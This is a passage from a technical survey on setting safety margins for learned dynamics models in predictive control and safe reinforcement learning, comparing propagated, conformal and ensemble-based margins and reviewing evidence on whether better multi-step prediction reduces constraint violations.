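where $\hat x_k$ is the predicted position $k$ steps ahead and $m_k$ is the safety margin at that step. The margin usually grows with the horizon because the error does. If it is too small, the planner accepts plans that break the limit. If it is too large, the planner rejects safe plans and may find no acceptable plan at all.

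### Propagated and measured margins

An engineer can set the margins by propagating a one-step error bound through the model or by measuring the error at each horizon. With a one-step bound of 0.02 and a Lipschitz constant of 1.1, the recursion from the first section gives a margin of 1.15 at step 20. The planner could then accept only plans predicted to end below −0.15, so a cart that starts at 0 would have to back away from the limit. If 95% of the 20-step errors measured on held-out trajectories are below 0.3, the engineer can set the margin to 0.3 instead, and the planner can use positions up to 0.70.

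The propagated margin covers every error, provided the bound and the constant hold everywhere the plan goes. The measured margin leaves 5% of errors uncovered and applies only to conditions like those in the test. Part of the gap between 0.3 and 1.15 therefore comes from the propagated margin's broader coverage. The rest comes from assuming the worst case at every step.

Feedback can make the propagated margin much smaller. If a controller corrects deviations from the plan during execution, and the prediction accounts for these corrections, the factor that multiplies old errors may fall below 1. The table shows the margins for a one-step bound of 0.02.

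| Steps ahead | Growth factor 1.1 | Growth factor 0.9, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 0.18 |

With feedback, the margin at step 20 is smaller than the 0.3 measured without correction. However, the planner has to reserve part of the motor's range for corrections, so it can't plan to use full power.

### Margins when the model is estimated

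*State space models vs. multi-step predictors in predictive control* (Köhler, Wabersich and colleagues, 2022) compares the two approaches for linear systems with normally distributed disturbances. A state-space model is a linear one-step model, and a multi-step predictor is a linear direct model with separate parameters for each horizon. No finite margin covers every normally distributed disturbance, so the paper uses chance constraints, which are limits that must hold with a stated probability, such as 90%.

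If the engineer knows the true parameters, both models lead to the same plan. The plans differ when the parameters are estimates, because a rollout of the state-space model multiplies the uncertain parameters together. This generally makes the exact worst case intractable to compute. Engineers usually compute a tube instead, which is a sequence of sets that together contain every trajectory the uncertain model allows. They compute each set from the one before.

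A tube that treats each step separately can be too wide, because it lets an unknown but fixed parameter take different values at different steps. Suppose a system keeps a fixed fraction $a$ of its state at each step, where $a$ is unknown but lies between 0.8 and 1.0. It starts at −1 and receives a single push of 1, so its next state is $1-a$, which is at most 0.2. After five steps, the state is $a^4(1-a)$, which is at most about 0.08. The tube allows 0.2 because it combines $a=0.8$ at the first step with $a=1.0$ at the later ones.

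A multi-step predictor avoids this, because its prediction at each horizon is linear in that horizon's parameters. For a limit on one variable, the margin of Köhler and colleagues has the form

$$m_k=q_k\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma_k z}+c\,s_k.$$

Here $z$ contains the starting state and the planned actions, and $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance of the estimated parameters for that variable. The factor $q_k$ depends on the chosen confidence level and the number of parameters. The last term covers the disturbances and the uncertain starting state, where $s_k$ bounds their combined standard deviation and $c$ sets the probability. Larger planned actions increase the margin because they amplify any error in their estimated effects.

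To satisfy a limit with 90% probability, the planner can use a region that contains the true parameters with 95% probability and require the limit to hold with probability $0.9/0.95$, or about 94.7%, for every parameter value in the region. Köhler and colleagues prove that any plan that satisfies the tightened limits meets the chance constraints. They assume the engineer knows the covariance of the disturbances and how the errors in overlapping training examples are correlated. The proof covers a fixed list of actions, without replanning.

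The probability also applies to each step separately. If a cart has a 90% chance of staying within its limit at each of 20 steps, and the outcomes are independent, it has only a 12% chance of staying within it for all 20. Real errors at neighbouring steps are strongly related, so the chance would usually be higher, but the per-step guarantee alone is not enough to calculate how much higher.

### Simulations with identified predictors

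Köhler and colleagues gave no simulations. Balim, Carron and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control*, extended the method to systems with noisy sensors that measure only part of the state, and tested the extended version. They fit a state-space model but use it only to estimate the hidden states with a Kalman filter, which combines the model's predictions with the noisy readings. They then fit the multi-step predictors to those estimates.

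They also reduced the factor $q_k$ to 1.96 at every horizon. The earlier formula protects against every parameter error in a region with one dimension per parameter, although only one combination of parameters affects a given limit. In their test system, the 20-step predictor has 78 parameters, so the earlier formula gives a $q_k$ of about 10.

Balim and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on a simulated chain of three masses connected by springs and dampers. A motor pushed the last mass, and noisy sensors measured only the positions. In each trial, they fitted new models to a 1,000-step recording and planned 20 steps ahead. Each position had to stay below 0.05 with 90% probability at every step.

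| Method | Trials with an acceptable plan | Highest violation rate at any step |
|---|---|---|
| Tube from the state-space model | 0% | no plans to test |
| Multi-step predictors, earlier margin | 58.9% | not reported |
| Multi-step predictors, new margin | 99.2% | 3.7% |
| True model, for comparison | not reported | 10.0% |

The new margins met the 90% requirement but were still larger than necessary, since the highest violation rate at any single step was 3.7%, well below the permitted 10%. The share of trials with a violation at any step could be higher than 3.7%. Planning took 40 milliseconds, compared with 5 for the true model.

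The tube method failed in every trial partly because the limit was tight, and with a looser limit it would have found some plans. But it is unlikely to be a deliberately weak baseline, because it came from the same research group. It also gave much wider ranges than the multi-step predictors in a separate test with constant actions.

The guarantee assumes that parameter errors are normally distributed with the calculated covariance, which is true only in the limit of unlimited data. It also assumes that the planner doesn't underestimate the noise. In the simulation, the researchers supplied the noise covariances up to a scale factor. Balim and colleagues leave replanning, nonlinear systems and unstable systems to future work, so the results don't carry over directly to a neural dynamics model.

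### Where state-space models keep an advantage

A state-space model has far fewer parameters than a set of direct predictors. These parameters often correspond to physical quantities such as damping, so an engineer can use existing knowledge to reduce the data needed. Köhler and colleagues also recommend state-space models for unstable systems. State-space models make long planning problems faster to solve, because each predicted state depends directly only on the one before.

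The other main advantage of tubes is recursive feasibility, which means that if an acceptable plan exists now, one will also exist when the planner replans at the next step. A well-designed tube ensures this, but separate predictors can lose it because their predictions for the same moment may disagree.

Suppose the 20-step predictor puts the cart at 0.70 with a margin of 0.30, so its position should be between 0.40 and 1.00. One step later, the 19-step predictor puts the cart at 0.74 for the same future moment, with a margin of 0.29, so the range becomes 0.45 to 1.03. The planner now has to reject the rest of its plan, even though the cart has moved as expected.

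Steffen and Cannon solve this in *Robust Multi-step Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Stability* (2026) by letting the planner reuse the older prediction. If the old and new predicted ranges are both certain to contain the real position, it must lie where they overlap, and therefore below 1.00. No older prediction reaches the final step of the new plan, so the planner shortens its horizon when necessary.

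This proof requires margins that cover every possible error, so it doesn't hold for a measured 95% margin. Steffen and Cannon note that errors from a finite sample give only approximate bounds. To guarantee a bound, the engineer must know the true dynamics and the limits on the disturbances, and again propagate those disturbances through the system.

Other methods obtain guarantees under replanning by restricting the systems they cover. *Sampling-based Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control under Data Uncertainty* (Teutsch, Kerz et al., 2024) assumes a linear system with bounded disturbances and requires the first predicted step to be safe under every possible disturbance within those bounds. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (Bartos, Didier et al., 2025) allows normally distributed disturbances in a linear system, and its planner optimises feedback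 policies instead of fixed actions.

### Conformal margins

Split conformal prediction sets a margin from measured errors without assuming a linear model or normally distributed errors. The engineer keeps some trajectories out of training, runs the model on them and sorts the errors at each horizon. With $n$ calibration trajectories and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the margin is the error with rank

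$$\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. With 99 trajectories and a target of 95%, this is the 95th smallest error.

The rule works because a new trajectory's error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places among the 99 sorted calibration errors. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. This requires the trajectories to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Overlapping windows from a few episodes do not count as 99 trajectories. For a limit in one direction, the engineer sorts the differences between the true and predicted positions, calculated as true minus predicted.

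The 95% coverage guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 trajectories, the coverage of a particular margin typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. With fewer than 19 trajectories, even a margin equal to the largest observed error does not guarantee 95% coverage.

Setting a 95% margin separately at each horizon doesn't guarantee 95% coverage of the whole trajectory. To guarantee this over 20 steps by splitting the 5% equally, each step needs 99.75% coverage, which takes at least 399 calibration trajectories. Calibrating one number per trajectory takes far less data, such as the largest error after dividing each step's error by its typical size. If the typical sizes come from other data, 99 trajectories are enough. The engineer multiplies the 95th smallest of the 99 numbers by the typical error at each step to get the margins.

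### Plans selected for predicted safety

A planner chooses plans using the model's predictions, but the calibration trajectories were not selected this way. This breaks the exchangeability assumption, so a calibrated margin does not remove the search effect described in the first section.

Suppose the errors are normally distributed around zero and a margin of 0.3 covers 95% of them, so the planner accepts predictions up to 0.70. It considers 200 fast plans that would all end at 1.10. Each passes only if the model underestimates its final position by at least 0.40, which happens 1.4% of the time. If the errors are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one plan passes, in which case a planner that prefers fast plans will execute one that breaks the limit, even with a correctly calibrated margin. Similar plans tend to have similar errors, so the real figure would be lower, but it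 could still be far above 5%.

*Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds the conformal quantile into the planning problem, using samples of the random quantities in the constraint. This suits a disturbance such as wind, whose distribution does not depend on the plan. However, a dynamics model's error varies with the plan, so error samples from recorded behaviour can still be misleading.

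The engineer should therefore calibrate the margin on executed plans that the planner selected, as in the test of the missed-violation rate. Changing the margin changes which plans the planner selects, so the engineer has to collect new plans after each change. The final check should use the final margin and new starting states.

### Ensemble disagreement over long rollouts

The margins described so far are the same everywhere, although most models are more accurate in familiar conditions. An ensemble can be used to vary the margins, because its models' predictions tend to differ more where there is less data to learn from. Singh, whose tests of rollout training were described earlier, also examined a follow-up to the Robotic World Model that lowers the predicted reward where five predictors disagree.

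In 100-step rollouts on the ten released episodes, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. It also ranked errors better than the number of steps since the start of the rollout did.

But the disagreement was far too small to use as a margin. If it were the standard deviation of normally distributed errors, 68% of errors would fall within it. Only 4.6% did over 100 steps, and only 16% did even at the first step, where the input is a true state.

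This is partly because the predictors share one recurrent network and have only small separate output layers, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The released code also feeds the average of their predictions back to all of them. Their disagreement at step 100 therefore measures only how much their next-step predictions differ given the same history, and leaves out the error that has built up in that history.

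When Singh let each predictor continue from its own outputs, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. On held-out episodes, with every member rolled out separately, ensembles of three separately trained models covered 48% of errors, compared with 42% for the shared-network version. No ensemble can detect errors that all its members share.

Each predictor also outputs its own standard deviation, but this was even less useful. The training loss is the squared error of a random sample from the predicted distribution. For a predicted mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and true value $y$, its expected value is

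$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma=0$ however noisy the data are. On synthetic data with known noise, replacing this loss with a Gaussian likelihood recovered the correct noise level. Anyone who plans to base a margin on a model's predicted standard deviation should check which loss the code uses.

### What rescaling repaired

No single constant can correct the disagreement at every horizon, because the required factor grew from 6.6 at one step to 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368. Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth, holding out each episode in turn. Coverage within one standard deviation was then within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon he reported.

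Rescaling still left too many large errors uncovered. A margin of two rescaled standard deviations should cover 95% of normally distributed errors, but over 100 steps it covered only 84% because the errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution. A planner using that margin would leave about 16% of errors uncovered instead of 5%, and these are the errors most likely to cause a violation.

The released model may have trained on the same ten episodes, so Singh repeated the test with his own models on episodes held out from their training. Average coverage over 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly the target. However, when he checked each fitted factor on individual held-out cases and horizons, only 72 of 180 results were close enough to count as calibrated, so a factor that is right on average can be badly wrong for a particular run.

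An engineer can still use the ranking by dividing each calibration error by the disagreement and taking the conformal quantile of these ratios at each horizon. If the quantile is 8, a disagreement of 0.02 gives a margin of 0.16, and a disagreement of 0.05 gives 0.40. Calibrating directly at 95% doesn't require normally distributed errors, but it needs at least 19 independent episodes, and Singh had only nine for each fit.

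## Testing whether better prediction reduces violations

A safety margin allows for prediction error, and a multi-step training objective tries to reduce it. Lower error does not guarantee that the system will break its limits less often. For that, three things have to be true:

1. The training objective lowers prediction error over long horizons.
2. Lower error improves the predicted cost of the plans that the planner actually chooses, or their predicted distance to a hard limit.
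3. Better cost prediction for those plans leads to fewer violations when the system executes them.

Each study described so far covers part of this chain. Singh measured the effect of a rollout loss on error but did not train a policy. *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* also measured return, and Somalwar and colleagues measured control cost, but neither study imposed a limit. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues imposed a limit and counted executed violations, but they added the error to the dynamics by hand. The work on constrained diffusion planners compared planned with executed violations, but it changed how the planner enforces the limit without changing how the model learns to predict.

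### How a more accurate model can cause more violations

Suppose a cart has to stay below position 1.00, and the planner picks a plan with a predicted end point of 0.98. The cart exceeds the limit if the model underestimates its end position by more than 0.02. If the model is unbiased and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, this happens 42% of the time.

Suppose a different model has a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of only 0.06, but its predictions are 0.05 too low on average. Squared RMSE equals squared bias plus variance, so the random part of the error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.06^2-0.05^2}\approx0.033$. The cart ends at 1.03 on average and exceeds the limit 82% of the time.

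| | Unbiased model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Average real position | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Chance of exceeding 1.00 | 42% | 82% |
| Highest prediction the planner can accept for a 5% violation rate | 0.836 | 0.895 |

In the last row, each model has its own calibrated margin. The planner then breaks the limit 5% of the time with either model, but it can use more of the track with the more accurate one. Better prediction can therefore increase reward instead of reducing violations, and a study that counts only violations would miss this benefit.

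A bias in the other direction makes a model safer than its accuracy suggests. If the predictions are 0.05 too high and the random error is still 0.033, the plan predicted to end at 0.98 breaks the limit about 2% of the time. Removing the bias nearly halves the RMSE but raises the violation rate to 27%.

Multi-step training can change the bias as well as the size of the error, for instance when a long rollout loss damps the predicted peaks.

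### No controlled test found

A direct test would change only the prediction objective and count the violations that occur during execution. None of the safe reinforcement learning systems discussed below was tested this way, and a search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such test. The search did not cover earlier years, so an older test may exist.

Some recent methods that train on rollouts do not isolate the effect of better prediction on violations. *BarrierFormer* (2026) trains its dynamics model on single steps and applies a multi-step rollout loss to the barrier function, so the loss improves the safety check rather than the prediction of future states. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a video model to tolerate its own imperfect predictions during rollouts, which is close to the idea behind relabelling. But it also trains the robot's policy under a cost constraint, so its safety results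 combine both effects.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) focuses more directly on predicting violations. Its one-step loss gives more weight to the state dimensions that are more likely to cause a violation. For example, if a cart's position is limited, an error in that position would count more than an equal error in a quantity with no limit. The method also uses conformal prediction to cover the remaining error and keeps retraining the model on data from the latest policy. An experimenter would therefore have to compare the weighted loss with an equally weighted one, keeping the rest of the method fixed, to find the effect of the weights alone.

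### Changing the penalty but not the prediction loss

Experiments that keep the prediction objective fixed and change the treatment of risk are easier to find. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) introduced SMBPO, which trains an ensemble of models to maximise the likelihood of single recorded transitions. The policy then learns from 10-step rollouts that start at recorded states.

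SMBPO treats an unsafe state as permanent and gives a reward of $-C$ at every step after reaching it. Let $H^*$ be the longest time between the point where a violation becomes unavoidable and the violation itself. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ and the dynamics are known and deterministic, the best policy avoids unsafe states whenever

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

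With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and $H^*=10$, $C$ has to exceed about 0.11. The agent receives this penalty at every step, forever, so the total discounted penalty is about 10.6.

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots, where a violation meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. Setting $C=0$ turns SMBPO into MBPO, the method it builds on. MBPO learned efficiently but caused more violations. Raising $C$ substantially reduced violations but made reward grow more slowly. The prediction loss and rollout length did not change, so neither can explain the difference. The learned models may still have differed somewhat, because each policy collects its own data.

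Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give exact figures for a similar comparison. Their method, CAP, adds a multiple $\kappa$ of the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost of each step. After each episode it adjusts the multiple:

$$\kappa\leftarrow\kappa+\alpha\,(J_c-d),$$

where $J_c$ is the real cost of the episode, $d$ is the cost limit and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty grows when the real cost is too high and shrinks when it is below the limit.

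One test limited the speed of a simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah. Every version used five one-step Gaussian models and planned 30 steps ahead. The table shows return and cost at the end of training, and how many of the 100 training episodes exceeded the cost limit of 152.

| Penalty weight $\kappa$ | Return | Cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost constraint at all | 2,331 | 344 | 78.7 |
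| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80.0 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70.0 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |

Without the penalty, the constrained planner exceeded the limit as often as one with no constraint, but by less. The adaptive penalty nearly eliminated violations while reducing return by only 8%. With the largest fixed penalty weight, the robot learned almost nothing, and it was safe for that reason.

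The adaptive rule responds to real costs, so it can correct a consistent underestimate without making the model more accurate. The uncertainty estimate may not be essential either. On HalfCheetah, it is the largest of the five models' predicted standard deviations. If this varies little between states, adding it to the cost has much the same effect as lowering the limit. Ma and colleagues did not compare their planner with one that used a lower limit instead.

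In a racing game played from images, where any skid counts as a violation, the adaptive penalty cut the number of episodes with a violation from 184 to 93, but it also cut return from 26.9 to 21.7. These versions used an image-based latent model and planned 12 steps ahead.

### Results on Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding obstacles. Safety-Gymnasium is a later version. Each unsafe step normally adds 1 to the cost, and the usual limit is a total cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode.

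Two of the best-known model-based systems for these tasks, LAMBDA and SafeDreamer, use the recurrent state-space model behind Dreamer. Their training losses add up errors over recorded sequences, 50 steps long in LAMBDA and 16 in SafeDreamer. The model updates its latent state with the recorded observation at every step before predicting the next one, so this is not a rollout loss. Both systems then use the model for 15-step rollouts without observations.

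*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks. LAMBDA's average costs ranged from 9.1 to 23.1, and it was the only method in the comparison to meet the limit of 25 on every task. Its cost during training averaged about 36 per 1,000 steps, so it met the limit only after a lot of unsafe experience.

LAMBDA samples five plausible versions of its world model and uses the highest of their cost estimates. It also uses the highest of their reward estimates, to encourage exploration. When As and colleagues averaged the trajectories from the five versions instead, the resulting policies were less safe and earned less reward. The type of world model and its training loss stayed the same, so at least part of LAMBDA's result comes from how it uses uncertainty. The comparison does not separate the effect of pessimism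 about cost from the effect of optimism about reward.

One of LAMBDA's safe results also shows why violation counts need to be compared at similar reward. In the box-pushing task, its cost was 21.4, within the limit, but its reward was only 0.3. The box hid the goal from the robot's camera, so LAMBDA never learned to push it there. When the researchers made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely.

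*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reported 94.3% lower costs than earlier model-based methods such as LAMBDA, at similar reward, on five image-based tasks. Better prediction may have contributed, because SafeDreamer uses a newer version of Dreamer. But it also changed how the policy and planner handle cost, so the comparison cannot separate these effects.

A comparison with DreamerV3, which has the same basic world model but no cost constraint, is more informative.

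| Task | DreamerV3 reward | DreamerV3 cost | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing, cost for skidding | 775.1 | 580.1 | 763.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne, cost for hitting barriers | 32.2 | 56.4 | 25.3 | 0.43 |

In car racing, the constraint removed almost all the cost and reduced the reward by less than 2%. DreamerV3 was not penalized for skidding, so its high cost was not due to poor prediction.

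SafeDreamer's planning versions are also very cautious. They scale the predicted cost of a 15-step plan up to a whole episode and compare it with a limit of 2. In a 1,000-step episode, a single predicted unsafe step scales up to 67, so the planner accepts only plans with almost no predicted cost. Huang and colleagues set the limit above zero because the cost model predicts a small positive cost even in safe states, so a limit of zero could have ruled out every plan.

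Later work found that this caution can reduce reward. In a comparison by *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), SafeDreamer had very few violations but much lower reward, and it failed to learn two tasks with four-legged robots. It failed one of them because it needed episodes longer than 16 steps before it could begin collecting data, and that task often ended sooner, so this failure was unrelated to prediction. The same paper found that lowering the cost limit of a model-free method from 25 to 2 made both its reward and its safety worse, so a stricter limit does not reliably make a method safer.

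Other successors also change several things at once. *PIGDreamer* (2025) trains a second world model on privileged information, which the robot won't have when it acts. This takes 22% more training time than SafeDreamer. If PIGDreamer reduces violations, the extra information could be improving the predictions, the policy or both. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs many random rollouts through an ensemble of one-step models. It also has a recovery mode that ignores reward and is designed to restore the safety margin, which could prevent violations even if the predictions were no better.

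### The case for better prediction

The best theoretical support comes from Ma and colleagues, who adapted the simulation lemma to costs. Let $J_c$ be a policy's real discounted cost and $\hat J_c$ its cost in the model. Then

$$J_c\le\hat J_c+\frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[d_{\mathcal F}\big(\hat T(s,a),T(s,a)\big)\big],$$

where $d_{\mathcal F}$ measures the distance between the model's next-state distribution $\hat T$ and the real one $T$, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly future cost depends on the next state. If the error term is small and the predicted cost is well below the limit, the real cost must also be below it.

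The theorem averages one-step error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model, which is a good reason to train on rollouts. But a rollout loss minimises a different quantity from this one-step error. The theorem also only limits how far the real cost can exceed the prediction, so it does not guarantee fewer violations whenever the model improves.

Ma and colleagues also provide indirect experimental support. In 100 random grid worlds, the planner with no penalty approached the cost and return of the best policy as it collected more data, and only its model had to improve for this to happen. But about 10 of its 30 successive policies broke the constraint along the way, while the planner with the adaptive penalty had no violations and almost the same final return. Better prediction may therefore be enough eventually, but the penalty makes learning much safer until then.

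Long-horizon accuracy should matter most when a machine needs time to avoid danger. A policy trained on five-step rollouts may not learn that a car needs eight steps to stop, and SMBPO's theory requires a horizon of at least $H^*$ steps. An objective that reduced compounding error could make a longer horizon usable, but a larger penalty or a wider margin cannot.

The closest test of whether better prediction reduces violations is an ablation of SafeDreamer. Huang and colleagues report that the loss for reconstructing observations and the size of the latent state both greatly affect how far the system can reduce safety violations. They conclude that accurate prediction of safety-related states improves safety. That is plausible, but the policy also takes the latent state as input, so a better latent state could help the robot recognise an obstacle in front of it without improving any forecast.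 The ablation also did not compare one-step with multi-step training.

### The case against relying on it

Huang and colleagues tested a planner that looked 15 steps ahead using the true simulator, so it had no prediction error. It still struggled to stay safe in a button-pressing task with moving obstacles, which suggests that prediction error is not the main cause of violations in that task. They attribute the result to the short horizon and the lack of a cost critic, a network that estimates the cost beyond the end of the plan. The planner also considered only 150 trajectories per iteration, compared with 500 for SafeDreamer, so it may have missed safe plans. A better dynamics model would not fix these limitations.

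Violations can also fall without better prediction. *CAPSULE* (2026) uses a dynamics model in which actions have a linear effect, which makes unsafe actions easier to correct. The model's training loss was comparable to that of a general neural ensemble, but CAPSULE had substantially fewer violations than other safe learning methods. Those methods differed from CAPSULE in more than their dynamics models, so this is weaker evidence than the penalty comparisons, which kept most of the system the same.

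Even a strong correlation between accuracy and safety would be hard to interpret, because safety limits restrict the data a model can learn from. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025), relaxing the safety limits on data collection lowered the mean squared error of safety predictions from 0.70 to 0.37, although the results varied widely. The system with stricter limits had a less accurate model because it had explored less. If each system collects its own data, those with more accurate models could therefore have more violations, even if better prediction would reduce violations when the data are the same.

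The evidence that penalties, constraints and pessimism reduce violations is stronger than the evidence that multi-step prediction does, partly because of which experiments researchers have run. An ablation that changes the penalty can show that penalties work, but not that a different prediction objective would have failed.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiment needs a simulator, where unsafe plans do no harm. A good start would be two versions of a cart with momentum and a fixed position limit. The model would receive the full state without sensor noise in one version and only a noisy position reading in the other. For linear models, one-step training should predict best in the noise-free version and direct prediction best in the noisy one. If prediction error drives violations, the ranking of the two methods by violation rate should also reverse. A penalty or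 cautious planner that is the same in both versions would not cause this reversal.

The experimenter records each dataset before training any model and uses the same recordings for every objective. The recordings should include states beyond the limit, as well as action sequences chosen in advance so that direct models can learn the correct effects. Twenty independent datasets would show whether a result depends on chance features of a single dataset.

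The experiment compares four models, each trained with a different objective: one-step training, an eight-step rollout loss, relabelling, and direct multi-step prediction. The experimenter puts the same effort into tuning each model and chooses its settings by held-out prediction error, without looking at violations. Adding the true simulator as a fifth model shows how many violations remain when there is no prediction error.

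Every model uses the same planner, with the same search, horizon, reward and margin. The planner has no uncertainty penalty, recovery mode or adjustment based on real costs, because these could hide differences between the models.

The experimenter runs each selected plan twice from the same starting state. The first run executes the whole plan without correction, which gives the missed-violation rate. The second replans at every step, as the real system would, and gives the executed violation rate. Comparing the two rates shows how much of the benefit of better prediction is already provided by replanning.

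A model that makes the planner overly conservative will produce few violations but also low reward. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test at five margins, plot each model's violation rate against its real reward, and compare the models where their rewards are equal. The results at a single shared margin are also worth reporting, because they show what would happen if an engineer replaced only the model.

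Detecting a fall in the violation rate from 10% to 5% with 80% power takes about 430 independent episodes per objective. Twenty datasets with 50 starting states each give 1,000 episodes, which leaves some room for similarity between episodes that use the same model. Confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole datasets, for the same reason Singh resampled whole trajectories. Running every plan twice for four objectives, five margins and two versions of the cart takes 80,000 short simulations, plus those with the true simulator.

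The measurements should include both the overall error and the signed error at the predicted peak, since the two can move in opposite directions. Together they would show where better prediction does or doesn't lead to fewer violations.

| Long-horizon error | Missed violations | Executed violations at equal reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | Lower | Better prediction improves safety |
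| Lower | No change | No change | The improvement is in states or variables that do not affect the limit, or a bias remains |
| Lower | Lower | No change | Replanning already corrects these errors, or the remaining violations come from the short horizon or limited search |
| Lower | Higher | Higher | The old model overestimated the danger, or the new one underestimates it |
| No change | Lower | Lower | The errors have become more cautious or moved away from the limit |

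A clear result on a cart would not show whether better prediction reduces violations for a walking robot or a car in traffic. The same experiment could be run in Safety-Gymnasium, where LAMBDA and SafeDreamer already provide world models and planners. The experimenter would have to keep the training data fixed, turn off the adaptive penalties and change only the prediction loss.
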